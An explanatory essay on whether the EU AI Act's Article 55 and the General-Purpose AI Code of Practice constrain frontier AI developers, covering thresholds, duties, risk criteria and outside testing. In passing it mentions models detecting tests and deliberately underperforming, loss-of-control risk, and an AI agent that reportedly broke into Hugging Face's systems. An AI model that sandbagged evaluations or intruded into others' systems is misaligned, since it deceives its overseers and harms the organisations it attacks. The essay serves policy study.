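# Do EU rules constrain the developers of frontier AI models?

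## What does EU law require of frontier AI developers, and what would count as constraining them?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of the Act covers finished products, which it calls AI systems. It bans a few kinds and sets conditions for others that it classes as high-risk. One chapter covers the models that companies use to build these products. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, supervises compliance with that chapter through its AI Office.

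That chapter is the part of the law that applies to frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that build models at or near the limit of current capability. Whether it constrains them depends on what it requires them to do and on what "constrain" means.

### Which models and which companies

A general-purpose model is an AI model that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that developers can build into many products. The usual example is the model behind a chatbot, which may also write code or run inside another company's software. The legal definition, which appears in the law firm Osborne Clarke's annotated text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), depends on "significant generality", which can't be measured directly. The European Commission therefore uses a rough numerical test, described in the *General FAQ*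 on its guidelines for model providers. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, used to measure computing work) and if it can generate language, or images or video from text, though there are exceptions in both directions.

A systemic-risk model is a general-purpose model that the Act treats as capable of large-scale harm. The test is whether its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because that is also hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model meets the test if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the figure for general-purpose models. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, CSET (2025), put GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet above that threshold. The threshold stays fixed until the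 Commission amends it, so as training runs grow it will also cover models that are some way behind the frontier.

A provider whose model crosses the threshold, or that learns it will, must notify the Commission within two weeks. It may argue at the same time that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the extra duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the Commission's list of systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over AI, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

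The duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model (or has someone else develop it) and places it on the EU market under its own name, for money or for free. Providers based outside the EU have the same duties and must also appoint a representative inside it. A model is placed on the market when the provider first makes it available there, whether as a download, through a cloud service or inside an app. Some internal use also counts. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes an exemption for a model that its provider builds into its own system for purely internal processes, but the exemption does not cover systemic-risk models.

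Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that adapts another company's model becomes a provider itself only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original, and few adaptations come near that. Providers of ordinary general-purpose models are exempt from some paperwork if they release the model under a free and open-source licence, but providers of systemic-risk models are not. In practice, the heaviest duties fall on a small number of large companies, most of them American. The Commission's guidelines do not bind the courts, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

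### The four duties of Article 55

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 adds four duties for providers of systemic-risk models.

The provider must evaluate the model using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. It must also carry out and document adversarial testing as part of this evaluation, with testers deliberately trying to make the model misbehave.

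The developer must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, along with their sources. This is the broadest of the duties because it covers risks that may stem from a model's development, sale or use.

The provider must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", together with possible corrective measures. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The drafters wrote this definition for AI systems, not models, so there is some room to argue about when a model's provider must report an incident.

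Finally, the developer must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Commission says this is meant to prevent theft, misuse or the wider consequences of a malfunction.

How much Article 55 requires depends on the meaning of words like "adequate", "possible" and "state of the art". It sets no test that a model must pass and no level of risk that is too high, and it does not require a company to get approval before releasing a model. CSET called the Act "relatively vague" on how providers should carry out the duties, particularly the duty to assess and mitigate risks. Christoph Winter, who edits a scholarly commentary on these provisions, said in the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) that many of the most consequential ones "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation". The duties are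 still binding, and a regulator can make them more specific through enforcement. But until the Commission or a court does so, a company has considerable freedom to decide that what it already does is enough.

### The binding Act and the voluntary Code

The Code of Practice is the EU's main attempt to fill that gap. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright concern all providers of general-purpose models. Its Safety and Security chapter turns Article 55 into a process of written frameworks, risk assessments and reports. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance.

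Every provider of a systemic-risk model must comply with Article 55, but signing the Code is voluntary. Signatories may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, while providers that do not sign must demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance, which the Commission then assesses.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) on signing the Code, the Commission focuses on whether signatories keep to the Code. It expects other companies to explain how their own measures satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code's in a gap analysis, and warns that these companies may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. The Code is therefore the benchmark even for companies that refused to sign it. A signatory may withdraw at any time, but it is still bound by Article 55 and must then prove compliance some other way.

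Signing the Code does not make a company safe from challenge. Article 55 reserves the "presumption of conformity" for European harmonised standards, the formal technical standards that may one day replace the Code, although CSET described the Code as offering it. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny, a looser benefit that affects how the regulator uses its time but not what the law requires.

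*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral AI as signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta did not sign, as Soares reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026).

The duties and the power to enforce them arrived a year apart:

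| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | The duties apply to models that providers place on the EU market from this date |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the duties, including with fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply |

The Digital Omnibus, an amending package (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026), postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not change the three dates in the table or Article 55.

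The AI Office promised that from August 2025 to August 2026 it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith, and would work with them. So if the companies changed anything during that year, they did so without the prospect of an immediate fine.

### Four degrees of constraint

People who disagree about whether the EU constrains frontier developers often have different things in mind. One points to the text of Article 55, another asks for a model that a company held back. It helps to separate four steps, each a stronger form of constraint than the one before:

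1. A legal duty exists.
2. The company produces documents that it would not otherwise produce.
3. The company changes its testing, its safeguards or its security.
4. The company delays, limits or abandons a model that it would otherwise have released.

Whether each requirement of the Act constrains a developer depends on what the developer would have done without it. Frontier developers test their models and guard them against theft for their own reasons, including customers, reputation, fear of lawsuits and, in many cases, real worry about the technology. A company's compliance with a requirement therefore doesn't by itself show that the Act had an effect.

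Whether Article 55 constrains a company depends on what the company would have done without it. If the company already does what the article requires, the duty doesn't change its behaviour when it takes effect, but the company can no longer stop without breaking the law. How much that constrains the company depends on whether it would ever have wanted to stop.

New content in a developer's documents is better evidence of constraint than old content under a new title, such as a framework the developer had already published before sending it to the AI Office. Reviews of company practice that CSET cited in July 2025 provide a partial baseline. They found that almost no developers had defined their thresholds of acceptable risk. In one of the reviews, fewer than half the firms reported substantive testing for capabilities linked to large-scale harms such as biological or cyber terrorism. If a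 company had no written threshold then and has one now, the EU rules are a plausible reason for the change.

Changes in testing, safeguards or security are harder to attribute to the AI Act, because developers have many other reasons to make them. In July 2026, days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. According to Soares, OpenAI called this an unprecedented security incident. If OpenAI tightened its safeguards in the following weeks, the break-in would explain the change at least as well as the AI Act would, and timing alone would not show which was responsible.

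Delays and cancellations can be misleading evidence that EU rules constrain developers, because companies also hold models back when the models are not good enough, when computing capacity is short, or when their own tests alarm them. A release that skips only the EU suggests more directly that EU law is the cause, but the law responsible may be one on data protection or competition, since those also apply to these companies. A later release in the EU also doesn't show that the model became any safer.

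The obvious comparisons all have weaknesses. Comparing a company's conduct before and after August 2025 is unreliable because newer models are more capable, and a prudent company would test them harder with or without a law. Comparing the EU with the rest of the world works for release dates but poorly for safeguards. CSET thought it unlikely that developers would train separate models for separate jurisdictions, given the cost. If that is right, the European and American versions of a model will share most of their safety work, whatever caused it. Comparing Meta, which refused to sign the Code, with the signatories would reveal something about the Code but little about the Act, because Article 55 binds Meta too. The companies that chose to sign may also be those that had least to change.

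In July 2025, CSET judged that the Safety and Security chapter went "far beyond" what the industry was then doing. If so, companies that follow the chapter should by now be producing new documents and running tests they did not run before. But CSET's judgement rests on outside reviews of company practice, which may miss internal work, so the chapter may have required less change than those reviews suggested.

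## Is this the first binding version of frontier safety practice?

Frontier developers were testing their models for dangerous capabilities, and publishing rules for how they would respond to the results, before any EU law required it. Supporters of the EU regime count this in its favour. The Code of Practice adopts methods that companies had chosen for themselves, fills some of the gaps, and is tied to a law that carries fines. On this view, companies have been legally required since August 2025 to do safety work that they had previously only promised to do.

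### From promises to a Code

Anthropic published the first well-known safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In a safety framework, a company names capabilities that would make a model dangerous, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, and states which safeguards it will have ready when a model reaches them. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. These frameworks only work if the company knows what its model can do, so each depends on dangerous-capability tests. In these tests, staff or outside experts set the model tasks in virology or hacking, for example, and compare its results with a threshold. Companies usually publish the findings in a system card, which describes a model's tests and safeguards.

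Governments encouraged these practices but did not require them. In 2023 the leading American developers made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Meta and xAI, promised to publish safety frameworks and to hold back any model whose risks they could not keep below thresholds they had set.

Companies kept these promises unevenly. Siméon Campos founded SaferAI, an organisation that rates developers' safety frameworks. In *The EU Code of Practice* (2025), he described how developers chose which risks to cover, so one framework dealt with persuasion and another with cyberattacks, and no company was ahead on everything. He also pointed out that Google released Gemini 2.5 well before its system card, and that OpenAI released a research tool built on its o3 model before o3's card. Under the White House commitments, companies had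 set up addresses where outsiders could report vulnerabilities. Campos recalled that someone later tested the addresses and found that almost no company fixed the problems.

Drafting of the Code began in October 2024 and produced three published drafts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. The chairs and vice-chairs came mostly from the field that had produced the voluntary practices, and included a co-founder of the UK government's AI safety institute. Model developers could give their views at more than ten workshops.

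The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) had 16 commitments for systemic-risk models, and the final text has ten. The drafters could have merged commitments, so the lower number doesn't show that they weakened the text, but they did weaken its protection for whistleblowers. That protection was in three drafts and, Campos said, "died in the last draft", probably because a large company objected, though he wasn't sure. The final text only includes not retaliating against staff who take concerns about systemic risk to the authorities in a list of examples of a healthy risk culture.

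### The ten commitments

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out what a company must do if it signs the Safety and Security chapter. In order, it must:

1. Write a safety framework. This contains the company's risk acceptance criteria, the safeguards that go with each level of capability, and a forecast of when its models will reach the next level. The company must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a systemic-risk model, and at least two weeks before release. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. It must reassess the framework at least every 12 months.
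2. Identify the systemic risks. Every signatory must cover the first four on the Commission's list, from chemical and biological incidents to harmful manipulation. It must also look for others, including risks to fundamental rights, and write scenarios for how each could come about.
3. Analyse each risk. The company tests the model, traces the routes by which it could cause harm, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. External evaluation is compulsory too, unless the model is about as safe as one that already qualifies as a safe reference, or the company searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Monitoring continues after release.
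4. Decide whether the risks are acceptable. The company applies its own criteria, with a safety margin, and may proceed only if the answer is yes.
5. Put safety measures in place. These must hold up against people who try to get round them. The text offers examples, such as filtering the training data or opening access to vetted users first, but leaves the choice to the company.
6. Protect the model from theft. The company must state which attackers it is defending against. The list has to include insiders and outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. A model is exempt if a more capable one is already free for anyone to download.
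7. Write a Model Report. This explains why the company judged the risks acceptable and what would overturn that judgement, and it includes the test results. The AI Office must have it by the time the model goes on the market. For its most capable models, the company must send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model's capabilities and behaviour haven't changed.
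8. Assign responsibility for risk. One arrangement that satisfies the text has a board committee overseeing risk, executives managing it, another executive with no role in research or products monitoring it, and an internal audit function checking the whole process.
9. Report serious incidents to the AI Office, with a first report due in two to 15 days depending on the harm.
10. Keep records and publish summaries. The company must keep its technical documentation for at least ten years after release. It must publish summaries of its framework and Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

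The AI Office can receive the framework long before a release, because the four weeks for approving it start when the company notifies the Commission. That notice may be due while the model is still being trained.

The Model Report can come much later. The company can submit the full report up to 15 business days (about three weeks) after release if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company promptly sends its reasons for going ahead with the release. The AI Office may therefore not see the detailed test results until people are already using the model.

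### The case its supporters make

The claim to be first comes from interface, a European think tank. Its brief *From Code to Compliance* (Prović and Soder, 2025) describes the AI Act's rules as "the world's first binding requirements for model documentation, safety evaluations, and systemic risk assessments" and the Code as "the first framework developed under, and linked to, binding legislation".

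Other supporters praise the Code's content without claiming that the EU was first. Henry Papadatos wrote in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) that the Code "meaningfully improves upon current industry practices" and sets a floor for later rules. Campos expected it to raise both the floor and the ceiling. CSET thought it would improve safety if enough companies adopted it. The Code's chairs called their text "the best framework of its kind in the world" in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

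Several of these people had a stake in the project. Prović is a policy officer at the AI Office, though she wrote in a personal capacity. Papadatos gave feedback on the drafts, and Campos's organisation advises companies on frameworks of this kind. Their forecasts of the text's effects deserve some caution, though their reading of it may still be right, and all of them found faults in it.

To my mind the best argument among them is

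 one that Campos drew from conversations with company representatives. They told him that the Code stood far higher on their list of priorities than any voluntary commitment, including the Seoul ones. Developers, as he sees it, don't neglect safety work because they are hostile to it. They neglect it because other work comes first, and a legal duty changes the order.

Campos also expected the standard to rise over time. Many of the commitments require "state of the art" methods, which the Code defines as going beyond best practice. If researchers develop a better test, the AI Office could ask companies to use it, perhaps within 8 to 12 months by his estimate. Under the voluntary system, researchers had to persuade each company separately, and companies usually didn't adopt methods that took money or time. But he expected the Code to improve the best companies more than the worst, because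 the worst would do the minimum and the EU alone would struggle to stop them.

### Is it binding?

Article 55 is binding, but the Code is only one way of complying with it. Samwald and colleagues state in the Code's opening objectives that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. A signatory that misses one of the Code's deadlines also has not automatically broken the law. Prović ties fines to breaches of the AI Act, which is more accurate than AI Frontiers' reference to fines for "violations of the Code".

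This matters most where the Code goes furthest beyond the wording of Article 55, which doesn't mention board committees or an executive who monitors risk independently of the product teams. The drafters cite Article 55 as the legal basis for those measures too, and the Commission could argue that a company with nobody in charge of risk cannot be assessing and mitigating it properly. A company that hasn't signed the Code could answer that it manages risk well enough in some other way. Campos considered internal governance the biggest change from existing practice, so the measures that would change companies most may also be among the hardest to enforce against companies that haven't signed.

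### Is it the first?

China had binding rules earlier. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) covers China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023, almost two years before the EU duties. The measures require a security assessment for public services that could influence public opinion, so the claim that the EU introduced the first binding "safety evaluations" is too broad if taken literally. But the Chinese measures deal mainly with what a service shows its users and what data went into it. They do not set out a process for assessing whether a model could help someone build a weapon or could escape its developer's control, which is the subject of the companies' safety frameworks.

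California's SB 53 comes closer to being the first, but it took effect on 1 January 2026, five months after Article 55 began to apply. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. These requirements overlap with the EU rules enough that METR (2025), a non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, drew on the Code, SB 53 and the common elements of company policies to write a single sample framework.

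The EU was first to impose a legal duty modelled on frontier safety practice, but California was first to be able to enforce one with penalties. California's attorney general could seek penalties from the day SB 53 took effect, while the Commission had to wait until 2 August 2026.

### How much of it is existing practice?

Supporters of the Code disagree about how much of it is new. Prović thought it would mostly "formalise and add legal weight to emerging international norms", whereas CSET thought it went far beyond what companies were doing. Three of the Code's requirements show how both could be right.

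The safety framework is mostly existing practice. A comparison by the Future of Life Institute (2025) lists an OpenAI framework from April 2025 and an Anthropic one from May. Both predate the final Code, though they are not fully independent of it because drafts were already public. The Code adds a common list of risks. Papadatos noted that when it came out, Anthropic's policy did not address manipulation and Meta's left out loss of control. He also considered the requirement to define risk levels in advance a major step forward. Campos thought companies were already doing something close to that, except that the Code's levels must be measurable. No company had announced, for each of its risks, the test score at which it would stop.

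A company could publish a system card late or leave things out, and answer only to its critics. The Model Report is a similar document, but signatories must send it to the AI Office by a fixed date, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The report must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can see some of the evidence behind the scores.

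Risk estimation is the clearest departure from what companies had been publishing. Their tests mostly measured what a model could do, while the Code also requires them to estimate how likely the resulting harm is and how bad it would be. Campos gave the example of a 1 to 10 per cent chance that, with certain safeguards in place, someone misuses the model to kill more than a thousand people. He believed some companies made such estimates privately but didn't publish them because of how they would look. But the Code also accepts a verbal score such as "moderate", so a company could meet the wording of the requirement with far less than Campos had in mind, unless the AI Office decides that the state of the art requires more.

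## Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

The company decides. Under the Code of Practice, a frontier developer identifies the risks its model poses, writes down how much risk it will accept, and goes ahead if the model's risks are within that limit. No official has to agree first. Critics say that companies are therefore grading themselves against standards they wrote. They are partly right. Independent experts wrote the procedure, and parts of it are strict, but the company writes the risk acceptance criteria that its model has to meet.

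### From a list of risks to a decision

The company begins by listing the risks. Samwald and colleagues name four that every signatory must include:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm.** The model makes it significantly easier to develop or use such weapons, or makes an attack significantly worse.
- **Loss of control.** People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
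- **Cyber offence.** The model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, for instance by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically.
- **Harmful manipulation.** The model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who take important decisions.

A company may conclude that its model adds little to one of these risks, but it can't leave the risk out. It has more freedom with other risks. It must search five broad areas (public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole) and decide which of the risks it finds are systemic. To count as systemic, a risk must be specific to the most capable models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale through the products that others build on the model.

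*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes the Code's list of four risks as a compromise. The Code's negotiators disagreed about whether to concentrate on extreme risks or give equal weight to others, such as those to fundamental rights, which the list barely covers. A company that finds its model discriminates against some job applicants could argue that much weaker models do the same, so the risk isn't specific to the most capable models and isn't systemic.

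The scenarios the company writes for each risk must be "appropriate", which leaves it to choose how many to write and how detailed to make them.

The rules for analysing the risks are tighter. The company's tests must be at least state of the art, and other researchers must be able to reproduce the results. Testers must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as people who might misuse it could. They must also guard against the model detecting a test and deliberately doing badly. The Code suggests that testers need at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. A quick automated test alone would not meet these requirements.

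The company must next set criteria for deciding whether risk is acceptable. For each of the four named risks, it must define tiers, which are levels of danger that it ties its safeguards to. The tiers must be "appropriate" and "measurable", they must refer to what the model can do, and at least one must be above the model's current level. For any other systemic risk, the company may use different criteria if tiers don't suit it. It must then explain how it will use the criteria and why they ensure that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.

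The company must also leave a safety margin that is "appropriate for the systemic risk". In setting it, the company must consider that the model may improve after the tests, that the tests may have missed something and that people may get round the safeguards. The Code gives no minimum size or formula for the margin.

Much therefore depends on the word "appropriate", which the Code's glossary defines as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk. A company may meet that standard through best practice, the state of the art or something newer. The glossary defines best practice as the methods that providers of systemic-risk models accept as best, so if the leading developers all use small safety margins, each can defend its own by pointing to the others. But signatories also accept, in the chapter's introduction, that appropriate measures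 will "often" have to be at least state of the art.

Developers may not have much of a state of the art to follow. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that the best current practice among frontier developers is still to rely on capability thresholds, and that methods for judging a model's overall risk are underdeveloped. A company can say with some confidence whether a model passed a virology test, but it has no established way to add a modest biological risk to a modest cyber risk and decide whether the total is too high. The Code nevertheless requires a conclusion about the overall risk.

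At the last step, a signatory may proceed with developing, releasing or using the model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they are not, or if it can foresee that they soon won't be, the signatory must take "appropriate measures" before proceeding. It must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary", add safeguards, and repeat the whole assessment.

This is a commitment to stop, which goes further than what Article 55 explicitly says, but only the company's own finding triggers it. The safety framework must state whether governments or other outsiders have any influence over the decision, and a company can comply by stating that they have none.

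### An invented example

In this invented example, a developer tests a new model on 100 simulated company networks, and the model breaks into 46 of them without human help. The developer's safety framework says that a higher cyber tier begins at 50 networks. In that tier, the developer must check users' identities and run a filter that reliably blocks requests for help with attacks. The filter isn't ready because testers can still get past it.

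Whether the developer may release the model depends on the safety margin in its criteria. Here are two versions it could have written:

| | Criteria A | Criteria B |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the higher tier | 50 networks | 50 networks |
| Safety margin | 3 networks | 10 networks |
| Reason for the margin | Scores vary by up to 3 between runs. Testers already used the best tools, so later gains should be small, and monthly retests would catch them | Scores vary by up to 3 between runs. Earlier models gained up to 7 within six months of release as users built better tools |
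| Score at which the higher tier's safeguards apply | 47 | 40 |
| Decision at a score of 46 | Release | Delay until the filter works |

Both versions look compliant. Their tiers are measurable and concern the model's capabilities, and each version includes a margin and a reason for it. If the developer has also defined a further tier at 80, both leave at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. An official checking the two frameworks against the Code's list of required contents could tick every item in both, even though one leads to a release and the other to a delay.

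The AI Office could still test the reasoning. If the developer's earlier Model Reports show gains of seven after release, the claim in Criteria A that later gains should be small looks weak, and the Office could ask why this model would be different. It could also ask whether real attackers have better tools than the testers used. If they do, the test itself fell short of the Code. The developer may have good answers to both questions.

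Like the margin, the way a developer counts refusals could also change the result. Suppose that the model refused to attack five of the networks, and that the developer counted those refusals as failures. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026), Martino Lena describes how OpenAI instead counted GPT-6 Astra's refusals as successes, on the assumption that the model was able but unwilling to do the task. Under that rule the invented model would score 51, and both versions of the criteria would delay it.

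Martino Lena considers OpenAI's choice defensible, but she objects that OpenAI's document doesn't distinguish it from a technical detail, when it determines whether the company risks overstating what the model can do or failing to detect it. The Code reduces the problem somewhat by requiring companies to give testers, where appropriate, a version of the model with few or no safeguards. That version should refuse less often, but the Code doesn't say how to count the remaining refusals.

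### When outsiders must test the model

The Code requires outsiders to test a model before release. For each systemic risk, a signatory must appoint independent evaluators and give them enough access, information and time. The evaluators must not depend on the company financially or operationally, and the company must not be able to control their conclusions. They also need expertise in the risk and experience testing models.

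One of the two exceptions applies when the company searches early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, but fails to appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges whether the risk is acceptable, though it again decides how much to allow.

The other exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one, known as the safe reference model. The company must show, for the risk in question, that:

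- it foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm;
- the new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight tests, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk;
- it knows of no other difference, for instance in design or safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

This exception suits a smaller or cheaper version of a model that the company has already assessed. It doesn't cover cyber offence for a new flagship that is clearly better at hacking than its predecessor, though it might cover another risk. So it shouldn't exempt the models that people worry about most, provided that the lightweight tests detect the improvement.

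The weak point is that a company's earlier judgement of its own model can excuse a newer model from outside testing. A model can serve as the reference if its provider placed it on the market before the Code came out in July 2025, even though it hadn't gone through the Code's process. A model released after that qualifies if its developer completed the process, found the risks acceptable and sent the AI Office a Model Report, which the Office must have received but doesn't have to have approved. In both cases the company must have no reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks unacceptable.

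A company might try to use the exception repeatedly, with each model slightly more capable than the last. The AI Office could argue that the text rules this out, because a reference model released since July 2025 must have completed the full process, and a model that skipped external evaluation arguably hasn't. But the rule on minor gains is loose enough that the Office would have to watch for repeated use.

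External evaluators also have no veto. The company chooses them and must explain the choice. It must give the AI Office any reports they have produced, as far as confidentiality allows, and say whether and how their findings affected its decision. If an evaluator concluded that a model was too dangerous to release, the company could still release it, but it would have to defend that decision in a document that the AI Office receives.

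A company also doesn't have to accept every outside tester who asks. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic didn't give the UK government's AI Security Institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release. The Code doesn't require any particular institute's involvement, so this alone wouldn't break Anthropic's commitments if other qualified evaluators did the work.

Companies that haven't signed the Code have a looser duty. Recital 114 of the AI Act, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, refers to testing models "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing" (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). A non-signatory could argue from this that tests by its own staff are enough.

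Experts consulted before the Code existed wanted more outside scrutiny. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports a survey in which 62 to 87 per cent of respondents, depending on the type of risk, agreed that independent audits before release would effectively reduce it, and 98 per cent thought such audits technically feasible. Respondents were judging safety assessments by auditors with suitable access. The Code's rule comes fairly close to that but falls short of an audit of the company's whole approach to risk.

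### The case against self-assessment

Companies have an interest in passing their own tests. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue that outsiders are right to distrust firms that check "their own homework", given the record of this practice in other industries. They want auditors to be able to choose the measures and criteria, not just confirm results on tests the company has picked. At present, they write, developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use non-public information.

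The paper's proposal goes well beyond the Code, but its listed authors include three people who helped to write the Code: Yoshua Bengio, one of the Code's chairs, and Markus Anderljung and Anka Reuel, two of its vice-chairs. The paper says that being listed doesn't mean agreeing with every claim in it.

The proposal also shows that full verification is far off. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, from limited checks that rely heavily on what the company says to audits that could rule out significant deception. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible. If they are right, the EU could not have required the top two levels in 2025, but it could have aimed for the second-lowest.

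*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) raises a different objection. It argues that no major system of AI regulation has defined acceptable risk in measurable terms or explained how to verify that a company has stayed within that limit. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes a similar problem for high-risk AI systems. Providers must reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, but the Act's criteria are often abstract, and it leaves part of the concrete assessment to the provider or to the organisation that uses the system.

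Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act builds the uncertainty about general-purpose models into the law, rather than resolving it, by making systemic risk a flexible category. A company could use that flexibility to exclude a risk, and the Commission could use it to include one that nobody foresaw in 2024.

Martino Lena makes the most specific criticism, writing that the AI Office "is enforcing against definitions it has little power over". The Code requires companies to justify their criteria but lets them decide what counts as an adequate justification and how much justification to give. She thinks more evaluators wouldn't solve this, because they would still be grading against the companies' own standards. The invented example supports her on this point, because an outside tester could confirm the score of 46 exactly without establishing whether the margin should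 be three or ten.

Some critics doubt the procedure itself. Kyrychenko and colleagues find that the Code specifies what a safety framework must contain but gives too little guidance on making it work. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that box-ticking under the Act makes AI safer only if the regulator correctly predicted which processes would prevent harm. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, warn that providers' wide discretion and industry's role in setting standards could weaken the constraints on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision. They add that the Act is tacitly based on the assumption that a model's risks stay fairly stable after release, which is a poor assumption for agents.

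The Code partly addresses that last criticism. A company must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to think that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds, for instance because the model has gained new tools or because a similar model has caused a serious incident. After release, it must also give some independent researchers free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the exception for similarly safe models applies. It generally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. Outsiders therefore have a way to show that the original judgement was wrong, but only after people have begun using the model.

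### The replies

Defenders of the Code say that fixed limits would quickly become outdated. A test that every model fails one year may be easy for most of them the next, and a legal limit tied to it would then either block harmless models or catch nothing. Martino Lena agrees, and thinks fixed safety standards may be the wrong thing to ask of regulators. Papadatos, writing in AI Frontiers, acknowledged that companies still choose their own risk tiers and decide what risk is acceptable, but thought it was still too hard for regulators to define the thresholds themselves.

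This is a good argument against writing test scores into law, but a much weaker one against a limit on harm, such as a maximum yearly probability that a model contributes to a mass-casualty attack. Such a limit wouldn't become outdated as models improved. Aviation regulators set similar limits for catastrophic failures, but they have decades of accident data to draw on. Nobody can yet estimate the probability for frontier models well enough to say whether a company has exceeded a limit. A limit might still be useful because companies would have to aim at the same target and explain how they reached it, though much of the dispute would then be about the estimate.

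A second reply is that writing the criteria down itself constrains providers. CSET accepted that providers decide what risk is acceptable, but saw a benefit in making them decide in advance, so that they can't quietly become more tolerant as a release approaches. They can still change the criteria, provided they record how and why and send the AI Office the new version.

The company must also give the AI Office "a detailed justification" in its Model Report, including details of the safety margin. The Office receives these reports from every signatory, so it can see, for example, whether one company leaves a margin of three and another a margin of ten. Neither outside critics nor the companies can make that comparison. However, the Office may not have the staff and access to check the underlying claims.

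Martino Lena proposes a way to make these comparisons easier. The Office would keep a public list of the unavoidable judgement calls in developing a model, such as how to count refusals or when to stop testing. Each company would have to state what it chose in each case and the principle behind the choice. The Office wouldn't dictate the choices, so her plan wouldn't settle how much risk is too much. But it would show officials which companies were outliers, and that may be the most useful thing for them to know at this stage.

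### What the Commission would have to prove

Finally, defenders point out that the Commission can contest a company's criteria. But it would have to prove a breach of Article 55 itself, not just of the Code. To fine the company, it would also have to show that the company acted intentionally or negligently. It would not have to show that anyone had been harmed, since Article 55 covers "possible" systemic risks.

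How hard this is depends on what the company did wrong. If its framework has no measurable tier for cyber offence, or gives no reason for its safety margin, the documents provide most of the evidence. The company could still argue that it manages the risk some other way, but it would have to say how. A company that ignored its own criteria would be in a worse position. If its records show that the model reached a tier and the company released it without that tier's safeguards, the company failed to mitigate a risk it had itself found unacceptable.

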